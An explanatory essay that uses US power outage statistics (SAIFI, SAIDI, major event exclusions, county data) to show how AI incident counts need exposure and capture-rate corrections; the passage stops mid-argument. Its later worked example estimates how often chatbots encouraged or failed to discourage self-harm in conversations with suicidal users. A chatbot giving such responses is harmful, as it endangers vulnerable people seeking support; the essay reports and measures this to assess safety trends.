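# What Power Outage Statistics Teach About Reading AI Incident Records

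## How power outages and AI incidents are counted

Electric utilities in the United States report each year how often and for how long their customers lost power, and the federal government publishes state and national averages. Records of harm from artificial intelligence are newer and less standardized. They are mostly public databases of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and people tend to cite the totals. An average or a total can look moderate even when a small part of the population bears most of the harm. Whether AI records hide such cases, as outage averages can, depends largely on what each number includes.

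### Outages

The standard measures come from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that writes technical standards. Its guide to reliability indices (IEEE, 2012) defines a sustained interruption as any loss of power that lasts more than five minutes. A customer is a metered service point with an active bill account, so a family of six and a factory each count as one customer if each has one meter.

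SAIFI, the System Average Interruption Frequency Index, is the number of sustained interruptions an average customer has in a year:

SAIFI = (customers interrupted, added up over all outages) ÷ (customers served)

SAIDI, the System Average Interruption Duration Index, is the total time an average customer is without power in a year. Its numerator is in customer-minutes, where one customer-minute is one customer without power for one minute:

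SAIDI = (customer-minutes of interruption, added up over all outages) ÷ (customers served)

CAIDI, the Customer Average Interruption Duration Index, is the average time it takes to restore service once it has failed:

CAIDI = (customer-minutes of interruption) ÷ (customers interrupted) = SAIDI ÷ SAIFI

Suppose a utility serves 1,000 customers and has three outages in a year.

| Outage | Customers without power | Minutes | Customer-minutes |
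|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen branch | 500 | 60 | 30,000 |
| Failed transformer | 200 | 90 | 18,000 |
| Ice storm | 100 | 720 | 72,000 |
| Total | 800 | | 120,000 |

SAIFI is 800 ÷ 1,000, or 0.8 interruptions per customer. SAIDI is 120,000 ÷ 1,000, or 120 minutes. CAIDI is 120,000 ÷ 800, or 150 minutes. If a circuit breaker had also cut off all 1,000 customers for two minutes, none of these figures would change, because the indices exclude interruptions of five minutes or less.

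SAIFI, SAIDI and CAIDI are the same whichever customers lost power. The three outages may have hit different neighbourhoods, so that 800 customers had one outage each and 200 had none. Or 100 customers at the end of one rural road may have had all three, for a total of 870 minutes each, while half of the utility's customers never lost power. The IEEE guide has an index that would distinguish these cases, the share of customers with *n* or more sustained interruptions. For three or more, that share is zero in the first case and 10% in the second, but the federal reporting form does not include it.

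The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, issues that form, and utilities must file it every year. Utilities that calculate SAIDI and SAIFI enter both, along with the number of customers they used in the calculation. Those that do not calculate them say so on the form. States also have their own rules. One printed in the New Mexico Register (2024) requires investor-owned utilities to report a set of reliability metrics to the state's regulator each year.

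Utilities usually report the indices both with and without major events, which are storms or other disruptions large enough to obscure ordinary performance. Under IEEE's statistical method for identifying them, a utility takes its SAIDI for each day of the past five years, leaves out days with no interruptions, and converts the rest to natural logarithms. It then finds the mean (α) and standard deviation (β) of these logarithms. Any day in the following year with a SAIDI above e^(α + 2.5β) is a Major Event Day. In the guide's example, the threshold is about 67 minutes. On one sample day, 700 of a utility's 2,000 customers lost power for more than eight hours and another 200 lost it for 20 minutes, which gives a SAIDI for that day of about 182 minutes, well above the threshold. Utilities that do not use this method decide for themselves what a major event is.

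Including major events raises SAIDI substantially. EIA's *Reliability Metrics Using Any Method of U.S. Distribution System by State* puts the national SAIDI for 2024 at 611.3 minutes, a little over ten hours, with a SAIFI of 1.521 and a CAIDI of 401.9 minutes. Without major events, SAIDI falls to 126 minutes. Most of the gap came from hurricanes, including Beryl, Helene and Milton, according to EIA's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025). South Carolina had the highest SAIDI of any state at 3,136.5 minutes, more than two days. Without major events, its SAIDI was 117.8 minutes, slightly better than the national average. Massachusetts had a SAIDI of 102 minutes with major events included. Even the state averages show that the national figure of 611 minutes poorly describes many people's experience.

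It would be unfair to blame the indices for this, because IEEE wrote its guide to make reporting consistent among utilities and help them make comparisons, and regulators use the results to judge how well a company runs its whole network. The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Electric Utility Reliability Report 2025* (2026) recommends reading the indices over several years, since a short run may be atypical. The formulas would work just as well for a single circuit or a county if someone had the data. In *Revealing growing and disparate vulnerability in the U.S. power system*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) built their own county measures because SAIDI and SAIFI usually describe a utility's whole system, and they found more frequent and longer outages in coastal regions. They also write that the indices exclude major events, which is too strong, since the federal form has room for figures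 with and without those events.

### AI incidents

AI incidents have no equivalent of the five-minute rule. The closest thing to an official definition is in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect basic, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not is an AI hazard.

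Other definitions cover different events. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a working rule that includes alleged harms and near misses, such as a self-driving car that runs a red light and hits nobody. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a stricter definition, which requires an identifiable entity that experienced harm and a direct link from that harm to the behaviour of an AI system. CSET's annotators applied this test to part of the AI Incident Database. According to the database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 21 of 28 incidents in transport and storage passed, compared with only six of 15 in education. A change of definition therefore alters the mix of incidents as well as the total, which affects comparisons between settings.

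The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, is the best-known public collection. Anyone may submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with one already on file. In 2024 the database held a little over 750 incidents, and by mid-November 2026 its incident numbers had reached 1828. The pace of new entries has picked up. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed 108 for the three months to the end of January, and Atherton's August roundup (2026) listed 148 for the three months to the end of July. Some of that growth comes from editors catching up on old news, so it does not measure how fast harm is growing.

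OECD's monitor is far bigger because it is almost entirely automated. A news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day groups them into events and passes on those that mention AI. One language model removes events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event gets the label that most of its articles received. Another model writes the summary, fills in details such as the country and the type of harm, and merges duplicates. About 1,000 events go through this process each day. OECD's account of the method lists around 10 resulting incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

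In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 entries, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database, but this doesn't show that it had found ten times as much harm. Its entries for a few days that month include a man's use of ChatGPT to forge a £154 million takeover bid, which is plainly an incident. They also include 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas, a forecast of job losses in Germany over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre components. According to the lobbying entry, no harm had occurred.

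The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) indexes similar public reports by its own methods and includes controversies as well as incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker reclassifies reports from the AI Incident Database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that a language model rates each incident for severity and sorts it by cause and type of risk. MIT's team tested this method on ten incidents that two human experts had also rated. The experts agreed only modestly with each other on severity (0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so severity ratings deserve some caution whether a person or a model makes them. Because the tracker uses the AI Incident Database's entries, adding the two totals would count the same incidents twice.

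Entries in the AI Incident Database also vary widely in how much harm they cover. One entry covers a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people, and another covers Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. Yet two delivery robots that crashed into Chicago bus shelters, two days apart, have separate entries. Paeth and colleagues discuss this problem and find no clean solution, because news reports often lump many harms together or omit the details needed to separate them. A utility that counted outages this way would record the fallen branch and the ice storm as one event each, without recording how many customers lost power in either.

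### From a count to a rate

A utility knows how many customers it has because it bills them, and it reports that number on the federal form alongside SAIDI and SAIFI. Anyone can then combine figures from different utilities correctly. If the invented utility (1,000 customers, SAIDI of 120 minutes) merged with a neighbour that has 9,000 customers and a SAIDI of 20 minutes, the joint SAIDI would be 300,000 customer-minutes divided by 10,000 customers, or 30 minutes. A database compiled from news has no comparable total. Atherton's August roundup counts 18 new entries involving robots, vehicles and other physical systems, but the database has no count of total trips or hours of operation to compare them with.

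The missing number is exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm. For outages, it is the number of customers served over a year. For a robotaxi it might be miles driven, and for a chatbot, conversations held. Suppose a hospital triage tool makes one million assessments in a year and a companion app for teenagers holds 100 million conversations. A database has 10 incidents for the tool and 50 for the app. The app looks five times worse by count, but the tool looks twenty times worse per million uses, with 10 recorded incidents to the app's 0.5. The second comparison treats an assessment and a conversation as comparable units, which is debatable.

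A stratum is one of the groups into which an analyst divides a total. The states in EIA's table are strata. The strata in the invented case are deployment settings, meaning where and for what purpose people use an AI system, such as hospital triage or teenage companionship.

Capture rate is the share of incidents that occurred which a given record contains. Say the database catches half of the triage tool's failures, because hospitals keep good files, but only one in a hundred of the app's, because they happen in private. Then the true numbers are 20 and 5,000, or 20 and 50 per million uses, and the app is worse after all. In general, for any stratum,

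recorded incidents = exposure × true rate of incidents × capture rate

and a database of news reports supplies only the left-hand side. Outage statistics do much better on this score. The utilities behind EIA's 2024 table serve about 95% of the country's customers.

The share of AI incidents that gets recorded can change because one person gets curious. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, searched older local press coverage, and added at least 15 entries about Kosovo in three months. Many of those events were months old. The count rose because more of the harm was recorded, not because harm had increased, and Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

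Finally, a concentration is a stratum whose share of harm is much larger than its share of exposure. In the version where the 100 customers on the rural road sat through all three outages, they are 10% of the utility's customers but account for 87,000 of its 120,000 customer-minutes, or 72.5%. The utility can identify them because it records how long the road was without power and how many meters are on it, but an outsider who sees only a SAIDI of 120 minutes cannot.

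## What county data show about coastal outages

Many utilities post live outage maps online, so outsiders can see where power often fails without access to company files. EAGLE-I, a monitoring platform built at a US national laboratory, collects data from the maps of several hundred large utilities and estimates every 15 minutes how many customers in each county are without power. Li and colleagues analysed its records from November 2014 to December 2023, a total of 179,053,397 readings for 3,022 counties in the 48 contiguous states. They concluded that outages are more frequent and longer near the coast. This finding holds up only in part, mostly because a county can have an outage without a particular customer's home losing power.

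### What the study counted

For each reading, Li and colleagues divided the number of customers without power by the county's total customers. An outage event starts when that share reaches 0.1%, or 100 customers in a county of 100,000, and ends when it falls below that level. They chose the threshold to screen out customers who lost power for other reasons, such as disconnection for unpaid bills.

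The customer totals used as denominators are partly estimates. County totals were available only for 2022 and 2023, so Li and colleagues calculated each county's average share of its state's customers in those two years and applied it to the state totals for earlier years. For a fast-growing county, this method overestimates the number of customers in 2015, for example, and so underestimates the percentage who lost power.

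They found just over three million events, spread very unevenly.

| Whole study period | Average county | Median county | Highest county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage events | 999 | 888 | 5,761 |
| Total time with an outage under way | 118.8 days | 94.7 days | 890.3 days |
| Average time between events | 7.2 days | 3.4 days | 273.5 days |
| Average share of customers out | 1.51% | 1.02% | 100% |

The West, East and Gulf coasts stand out on the maps for both the frequency and the total duration of outages. In California, Washington, Maine, New Hampshire, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Florida, outages came less than two days apart. In most counties of Minnesota, Iowa and North Dakota, they came more than eight days apart.

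By contrast, the share of customers affected is higher in non-coastal states. Because this figure is an average over events, it doesn't support Li and colleagues' interpretation that a higher proportion of people inland suffered from disruptions. An inland county with few events could have a high share of customers out each time, yet its residents could still spend less time without power over the year than coastal residents.

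They also seem to have read the coastal pattern off the maps, since their methods include a statistical test comparing urban and rural counties but none comparing coastal and inland ones.

### Hours for a county and hours for a customer

The average county had an outage under way for 118.79 days in nine years and two months, or about 311 hours a year. The average American customer loses power for far less time. EIA puts the average for 2014 to 2023 at nearly six hours a year, of which nearly four came from major events. The paper sometimes presents the county figure as if it meant nearly 13 days a year without power, for instance when it describes counties as being without power once a week.

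The county data agree with EIA once the unit is a customer. Li and colleagues also added up the time that each customer was without power, and got 7.86 billion customer-hours, or about 858 million a year. Atkinson (2020), in *Major Storms Causing an Increase in U.S. Utility Power Interruptions*, gives a federal count of 154 million electric customers for 2018. Then:

858 million customer-hours ÷ 154 million customers = 5.6 hours per customer per year

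EAGLE-I covers about 90% of customers, and dividing by the number of customers it covers gives 6.2 hours. The same records therefore give roughly 6 hours a year per customer and 311 per county.

The two figures differ by a factor of about 50 because a county can count as "out" while almost everyone in it has power. If 1.51% of customers are out during a typical event, 311 county-hours come to about 4.7 hours per customer. This check is rough because it weights a county of 2,000 people the same as Los Angeles and a brief event the same as a hurricane, but it accounts for most of the gap.

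County size also affects comparisons between places. Two hypothetical counties have identical service. In both, each circuit serves 1,000 customers and fails once a year for two hours, and no two circuits fail at the same time.

| | Small county | Large county |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Outage events per year | 5 | 50 |
| Average time between events | 73 days | 7.3 days |
| Hours with an outage under way | 10 | 100 |
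| Share of customers out per event | 20% | 2% |
| Interruptions per customer | 1 | 1 |
| Hours without power per customer | 2 | 2 |

The county measures show ten times as many outages and ten times as much outage time in the large county, but a much higher share of customers out in the small one. Li and colleagues report the same pattern for coastal and inland areas, but here county size alone produces it. The effect has a limit, because in a county with more than a million customers, one failed circuit of this size doesn't reach 0.1% of customers.

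Real counties differ in population by more than this. Massachusetts has about seven million people in 14 counties, an average of half a million each. Iowa has about three million in 99 counties, or roughly 32,000 each. Even if every home in both states lost power equally often, a typical Massachusetts county would have outages much more often than a typical Iowa county.

The difference between urban and rural counties looks similar to the one between coastal and inland counties. Urban counties had more events, shorter gaps between events and a lower share of customers out. Li and colleagues suggest that dense building causes more accidents and equipment failures, and that rural areas have few alternative routes for power and are hard for repair crews to reach. Both explanations are plausible, but the size effect would produce some of this difference even if neither were true. Comparing coastal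 and inland counties with similar numbers of customers would show how much of the coastal pattern is not due to size.

### The coastal states in federal data

State SAIFI values avoid the problem because they count customers. SAIFI is the number of interruptions an average customer has in a year. EIA has published the state values for the last three years of the study, and those in the table below include major events. The last column shows the three-year average of SAIDI, the time an average customer is without power.

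| State | Gap between county outages | SAIFI 2021 | SAIFI 2022 | SAIFI 2023 | Average SAIDI (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | under 2 days | 2.49 | 3.00 | 3.31 | 1,051 |
| New Hampshire | under 2 days | 1.37 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 499 |
| Washington | under 2 days | 1.69 | 1.48 | 1.03 | 358 |
| California | under 2 days | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 290 |
| Florida | under 2 days | 0.93 | 1.48 | 1.02 | 462 |
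| Massachusetts | under 2 days | 1.22 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 314 |
| New Jersey | under 2 days | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 112 |
| North Dakota | mostly over 8 days | 0.88 | 1.30 | 1.06 | 285 |
| Minnesota | mostly over 8 days | 1.04 | 1.21 | 0.97 | 174 |
| Iowa | mostly over 8 days | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 108 |
| United States | | 1.43 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 373 |

Massachusetts and New Jersey were below the national SAIFI in all three years. The average New Jersey customer lost power about as often as the average customer in Iowa, and less often than the average customer in Minnesota. Maine does have frequent outages, about three times as many per customer as Iowa.

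The regional figures don't support the coastal claim either. New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania together had the lowest SAIFI of any census division in each of the three years. The division with the highest SAIFI in 2023 was made up of Alabama, Mississippi, Kentucky and Tennessee, and the last two have no coast.

These years weren't unusual. Citizens Utility Board's *Electric Utility Performance* (2021), a consumer group's ranking of the states and the District of Columbia, ranks Massachusetts 21st of 51 for outage frequency in 2019, where first is best. New Jersey was 19th and Minnesota 10th. West Virginia, which is landlocked, came last. By 2024, Massachusetts was down to 0.84 interruptions per customer, compared with 1.52 nationally.

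Customers in Massachusetts lose power about once a year, which is unremarkable, but in a bad year the outage can be long. Axios' *Massachusetts' average electrical outages grows* (2023) reports an average of 8.7 hours without power in 2021, up from 5.3 the year before, and a very large spike in 2018. EIA lists Massachusetts among the heavily forested states where falling branches commonly cut the power.

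A state average could still hide a stretch of shoreline with bad outages, but that wouldn't support the claim that Massachusetts as a whole has unusually frequent outages, at least as its residents would count them.

### How far places differ within an average

In 2024 the average South Carolina customer was without power for nearly 53 hours, compared with about 10 hours nationally. Hurricane Helene cut power to 5.9 million customers in ten states, at least 1.2 million of them in South Carolina, according to EIA.

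SAIDI is useful for finding concentrations because the arithmetic is simple:

(state's share of customer-minutes) ÷ (state's share of customers) = state SAIDI ÷ national SAIDI

South Carolina's ratio in 2024 was 3,136.5 ÷ 611.3, or about 5.1, so its customers had about five times their proportional share of the country's outage time.

State averages also hide differences between utilities. Inside Energy, a news outlet, found that in 2013 Minnesota customers of Willmar Municipal Utilities could have gone without power for one minute, while those of Nobles Cooperative Electric could have gone without it for 3,302 minutes, or 55 hours. That is longer than South Carolina's average in 2024, though Minnesota is one of the inland states where outages look rare on the county map.

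Dunn, Sohn and colleagues (2019), in *Exploratory analysis of high-resolution power interruption data reveals spatial and temporal heterogeneity*, studied a single utility in the western United States that serves nearly five million customers in 900 ZIP codes. They wrote software that checked the utility's outage map about every nine minutes from June 2014 to May 2017. Restoring power took 170 minutes on average across the system, but the averages for individual ZIP codes ranged from 10 to 1,000 minutes, even after the researchers excluded ZIP codes with fewer than 50 interruptions.

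They could not do the same for SAIDI or SAIFI because they did not know how many customers each ZIP code had. Average restoration time does not require that number, since it is customer-minutes divided by customers interrupted. Similarly, someone with a list of AI incidents sorted by city can compare how bad the recorded incidents were, but not how likely they were.

An average can hide large differences in outage time even within a dense city served by one utility. *Impact of power outages on the adoption of residential solar photovoltaic* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used outage records for 44 substations in Indianapolis, each serving about 8,600 households. In July 2023, the most unequal month in the ten years studied, customers of the worst 5% of substations were without power for an average of 81 minutes, more than 26 times as long as customers of the best 5%. Five per cent of 44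 is only about two substations, so the ratio is sensitive to one bad storm. Still, over the decade the hardest-hit areas formed a corridor from north to south through the centre of the city.

Restoration times can also be more unequal inland than on the coast. In *Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards*, Coleman, Esmalian and colleagues (2022) measured how evenly restoration times were spread across ZIP codes after Hurricane Ida struck Louisiana in 2021. The storm hit the coast hardest, but their index of spatial inequality was 63% higher in non-coastal areas, where the length of an outage depended more on where someone lived.

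Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Analysis shows power outages cost US electricity customers billions* reports that the total cost of outages to households tends to be highest on the coasts, where many people live. But the county with the highest cost per household for each outage, almost $400, is in inland rural South Carolina.

Li and colleagues compared county outages with a federal index of social vulnerability, which combines 16 census measures such as poverty, disability and access to a vehicle. Counties with higher scores tended to have more frequent, longer and larger outages, and the association strengthened over the study period. They caution that the relationship may differ within counties or between households, so the county data don't establish that poorer households lose power more than their neighbours.

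### Good years and bad years

South Carolina would have been a poor example of concentrated outage time in 2023, the year before Hurricane Helene. Its SAIDI was 167 minutes against 342 nationally, so its customers had about half their proportional share of outage time. Louisiana's SAIDI fell from 4,811 minutes in 2021, when Hurricane Ida hit, to 304 in 2022, according to EIA. Florida's figures for the four years from 2021 were 81, 1,146, 160 and 1,322 minutes, so a single-year ranking would put it among the best or the worst states, depending on the year.

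Inland states have such years too. In 2020 a derecho, a long line of violent thunderstorm winds, caused widespread outages in Iowa and damaged the state's only nuclear plant so badly that it closed early. EIA also records an ice storm that cut power across Oklahoma that October.

A few days can account for much of a utility's total outage time. At the western utility that Dunn and colleagues studied, the five worst days in three years made up 20% of SAIDI, and the worst 30 made up half. They also identified 14 periods when at least 50,000 customers were out at once, which covered 0.5% of their observations but contributed 40% of SAIDI and 13% of SAIFI. These large outages added far more to the time customers spent without power than to how often they lost it. Ten of the 14 periods fell in 2017, so a study that ended in December 2016 would have made the utility look much more reliable.

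The frequency of the rarest outages is the hardest to estimate. In *Exceedance Probabilities and Recurrence Intervals for Extended Power Outages*, Ericson, Cox and colleagues (2022) used data from 2015 to 2021 to estimate how often a customer should expect outages of different lengths.

| Region | Years between outages of up to 12 hours | Years between outages of over a week |
|---|---|---|
| Southern | 0.7 | 290 |
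| Central | 0.9 | 1,316 |
| Western | 1.0 | 1,479 |
| Eastern | 0.9 | 2,517 |

Customers in the South face more than four times the risk of an outage lasting over a week that customers in any other region face, though the risk of short outages hardly varies by region. Major hurricanes are part of the reason. A third of the customer outages they caused lasted more than three days, compared with a tenth for major outages in general. The exact intervals are not very reliable, because seven years of data are too few to observe a 2,517-year cycle and Ericson and colleagues warn that very few outages last over a week. The contrast between the columns is probably more reliable than any number in the last column.

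A comparison over time has to use the same unit throughout. Li and colleagues report that the number of county outage events kept rising from 2018 to 2023. The chance that a county had an outage under way for more than a tenth of the year was 2% in 2014 and 8.3% in 2023, although their 2014 data cover only November and December. These probabilities are for counties, using the 0.1% threshold, and give little indication of how long any resident was without power.

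National SAIFI fell slightly between 2021 and 2023, from 1.43 to 1.33. According to EIA, average time without power outside major events has stayed around two hours since 2013. Small outages may well have become more common, or utilities' websites may now show more of them. Li and colleagues think changes in coverage were too small to explain the trend, but the federal data give little sign that ordinary service has worsened for the average customer.

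### Leaving out the worst days

The IEEE rule for major events is called the 2.5 beta method because its threshold uses 2.5 standard deviations. If the logarithms of daily SAIDI followed a normal distribution exactly, about 0.6% of days, or two to three a year, would exceed it.

The line depends on a utility's own history. Suppose two utilities both have a typical day of 0.2 minutes of SAIDI, but one has steadier service, with a standard deviation (β) of 1.5 in logarithms against 2 for the other. Their thresholds are:

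Steadier utility: 0.2 × e^(2.5 × 1.5) ≈ 8.5 minutes

More erratic utility: 0.2 × e^(2.5 × 2) ≈ 30 minutes

A storm that leaves the average customer without power for 20 minutes is a major event for the steadier utility, which can leave it out of its headline figure. The erratic utility has to include the same storm because it counts there as an ordinary bad day.

There are decent reasons to leave such days out. Snohomish PUD (2025), a public utility in Washington state, excludes them because major events could skew the trend in daily operations. Even without them, its SAIDI for 2024 was 183.2 minutes, well above a five-year average of 120.9. If a windstorm had added several hundred minutes to one of the earlier years, the decline in routine service would have been hard to see. Massachusetts penalizes utilities that miss its service standards, and the Massachusetts Grid Modernization Advisory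 Council's *GMAC Meeting Background* (2025) explains that the calculations generally exclude major event days. Fining a utility for hurricane outages would do little to improve routine maintenance such as tree trimming.

Outage figures that exclude major events can mislead when they are used to describe what customers went through. In 2024, the average Florida customer was without power for 22 hours. Without major events, the figure is 66 minutes, and only five states and the District of Columbia did better. Landlocked West Virginia's SAIDI also falls, from 1,166 minutes to 486, but is then the worst in the country by a wide margin. Excluding major events lowers the national average and also changes how states rank, because it removes most of the outage time caused by hurricanes.

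Wildfires and winter storms have similar effects. In the Citizens Utility Board's 2019 rankings for time without power, California is 49th when major events are included and 19th when they are excluded, and Wisconsin moves from 43rd to 16th. The group publishes both versions because it considers the one with major events closer to what customers experienced that year.

### Which states have the most outages

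Outages are concentrated in some states, even when averaged over several years, but which states rank worst depends on the measure. The table below ranks states by the simple average of their annual figures for 2021 to 2024, calculated from EIA's published tables.

| Rank | Minutes without power, all events | Minutes without power, no major events | Interruptions, all events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Louisiana (1,607) | West Virginia (467) | Maine (3.1) |
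| 2 | Maine (1,225) | Alaska (271) | Alaska (2.7) |
| 3 | West Virginia (1,009) | Vermont (257) | West Virginia (2.6) |
| 4 | South Carolina (931) | Mississippi (247) | Louisiana (2.6) |
| 5 | Texas (789) | Maine (240) | Mississippi (2.5) |

Four of the five states with the most total time without power have a coast, and three of those are on the Gulf or the southern Atlantic, where hurricanes come ashore. This is the best support for the coastal finding in the federal data. The support is much weaker for outage frequency. Of the seven states where Li and colleagues found the shortest gaps between outages, only Maine is among the five with the most interruptions per customer.

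Four years is a short time over which to measure hurricane outages, and South Carolina's rank depends on one hurricane. Its SAIDI averaged 196 minutes over the first three years, well below the national figure. West Virginia's SAIDI was above 750 minutes every year.

Maine and West Virginia are the only states in all three columns. Maine has a long Atlantic coast and West Virginia is landlocked, but both are heavily forested. Hoff and Lindstrom, writing for the federal statistics agency, note that falling branches commonly cause outages in both states. A programme that paid for stronger power lines only in coastal states would miss West Virginia.

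## The case for one total, corrected for how much AI is used

SAIDI is already a corrected total, because it divides by the number of customers. AI incident counts have no such denominator, yet people read trends into them. Stanford University's AI Index counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites these counts as evidence that documented harm is accelerating and that deployment is outpacing efforts to make AI safe.

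The incident count grew by a factor of 2.4 in two years, but AI use seems to have grown faster. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, a sixfold increase. Many incidents don't involve ChatGPT, so dividing the incident count by ChatGPT's users wouldn't give a meaningful rate. Still, the count could rise this much even if each use of AI were becoming safer.

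Road safety offers a precedent for correcting a total for use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems that act with little supervision, cites a 90% drop in road deaths per mile over the 20th century. Annual deaths alone would have hidden much of that progress, because people drove so much more. A single overall rate also makes the most of scarce data. For many kinds of harm, the public databases hold only a handful of entries, and splitting them by state or age group leaves most groups with one entry or none.

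### From a question to a trajectory

Mengesha and colleagues estimate a separate total for each type of harm, rather than one total for all AI harm. They start from a four-part question. Their main case concerns people who talk to chatbots about suicide.

| Part | What it specifies | Chatbots and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and conversational AI systems |
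| Opportunity | What exposes them to the harm | The user seeks support regarding suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The system encourages suicide or self-harm, or fails to discourage it |
| Timeframe | The period | A calendar year (2024, then 2025) |

The subject and opportunity together define exposure. The harm in this case is a bad response, whether or not the user was injured afterwards.

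The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for each period and grades the evidence for each estimate. Direct measurements from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings, get the highest grade. Estimates pieced together from partial sources rank second, and ranges supplied by experts rank third. The analyst abstains if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree. The final answer gets the lower of the two grades. The harm recorded in incident databases serves only as a minimum for the true harm.

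Dividing harm by exposure gives harm per use, and the two trends together determine the trajectory.

| | Use growing | Use shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

"Concentrating" here means that fewer people are exposed over time but each exposure does more harm. This is different from a "concentration", which is a group that has far more than its share of harm and can exist under any of the four trajectories.

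### Chatbots and self-harm

Nobody publishes the number of conversations that fit this question, so Mengesha and colleagues built an estimate. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, kept the roughly 18% who are in the United States, and scaled up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. For January 2024 this gives:

140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 34 million US users a week

By December 2025 the figure was 243 million. They multiplied these numbers by 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). To estimate harm, they then multiplied by the share of responses that OpenAI considers undesired. Using OpenAI's results, they estimated this share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, when GPT-5 was new, and 8% from October,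 after an update.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Those with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Undesired responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm per use fell while use tripled, so the trajectory is Mitigating, even though there were about 1.6 million more bad responses in 2025 than in 2024.

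The incident databases look much more alarming. Matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from 8 to 77 in the OECD's monitor. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles from the OECD entries, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The estimate depends on the bold assumptions that other chatbots' users and responses resemble ChatGPT's and that the 0.15% from October 2025 applies back to January 2024. The 60% also covers the first seven months of 2025, so the whole improvement comes from the last five months of that year.

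The response rates are the weakest input. OpenAI measured them on difficult conversations, which it chose because its models were likely to fail on them, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably too high. The trend could still be right, but its size depends on the test. Clinicians who compared answers found 52% fewer undesired ones from the updated GPT-5 than from its predecessor GPT-4o, while the rates Mengesha and colleagues use imply a drop of 87%. If the clinicians' figure applied from August onwards and use grew evenly through the year, the undesired share for 2025 would be about 43% instead of 33%.

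OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reports fewer unsafe responses on hard test cases in the October version than in the August version. The rate fell from 12.6% to 6.7% in tests concerning self-harm intent, and from 19.5% to 11% in tests concerning instructions. Even under the pessimistic assumption that every other chatbot stayed at 60% and handled 40% of the conversations, the overall share for 2025 would be about 44%.

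### How sure the classification is

Mengesha and colleagues assign a probability to each trajectory. They give each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor, where a factor of two means the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. They used their judgment to set the factors at two for harm and 1.5 for exposure. A computer then draws thousands of random values within these ranges and classifies each draw, treating changes of less than about 5% as flat.

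With these inputs, harm per use falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14% and is flat in the rest. To account for doubt about the direction, Mengesha and colleagues subtract 14 from 82 and treat only the remaining 68% as classifiable. They divide that 68% between Mitigating and Escalating in proportion to the draws. Their published probabilities are 58.6% for Mitigating, 9.8% for Escalating and 31.6% for Unclassifiable. The 58.6% is easy to mistake for the probability that harm per use fell, which is over 80% on their inputs.

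The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, but here they aren't, because the harm estimate was calculated from the exposure estimate. If the user numbers are a third too high, both estimates are a third too high, so harm per use is unaffected. Almost all the uncertainty about harm per use comes from the response rates.

Self-driving vehicles have better data. Companies reported 537 crashes to the federal road safety agency in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while Mengesha and colleagues estimate that miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, and they put the probability that the trend is "Mitigating" at 91%. They abstained in three other cases: cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and deepfake investment scams. Scam victims at least file complaints,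 but nobody knows how many people the scammers approached.

### When a bias cancels

News-based databases miss most harm, which might seem to rule out using them for trends. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a bias matters less if it stays the same. Dividing the formula for recorded incidents in one year by the same formula for the year before gives:

change in recorded incidents = change in exposure × change in true rate × change in capture rate

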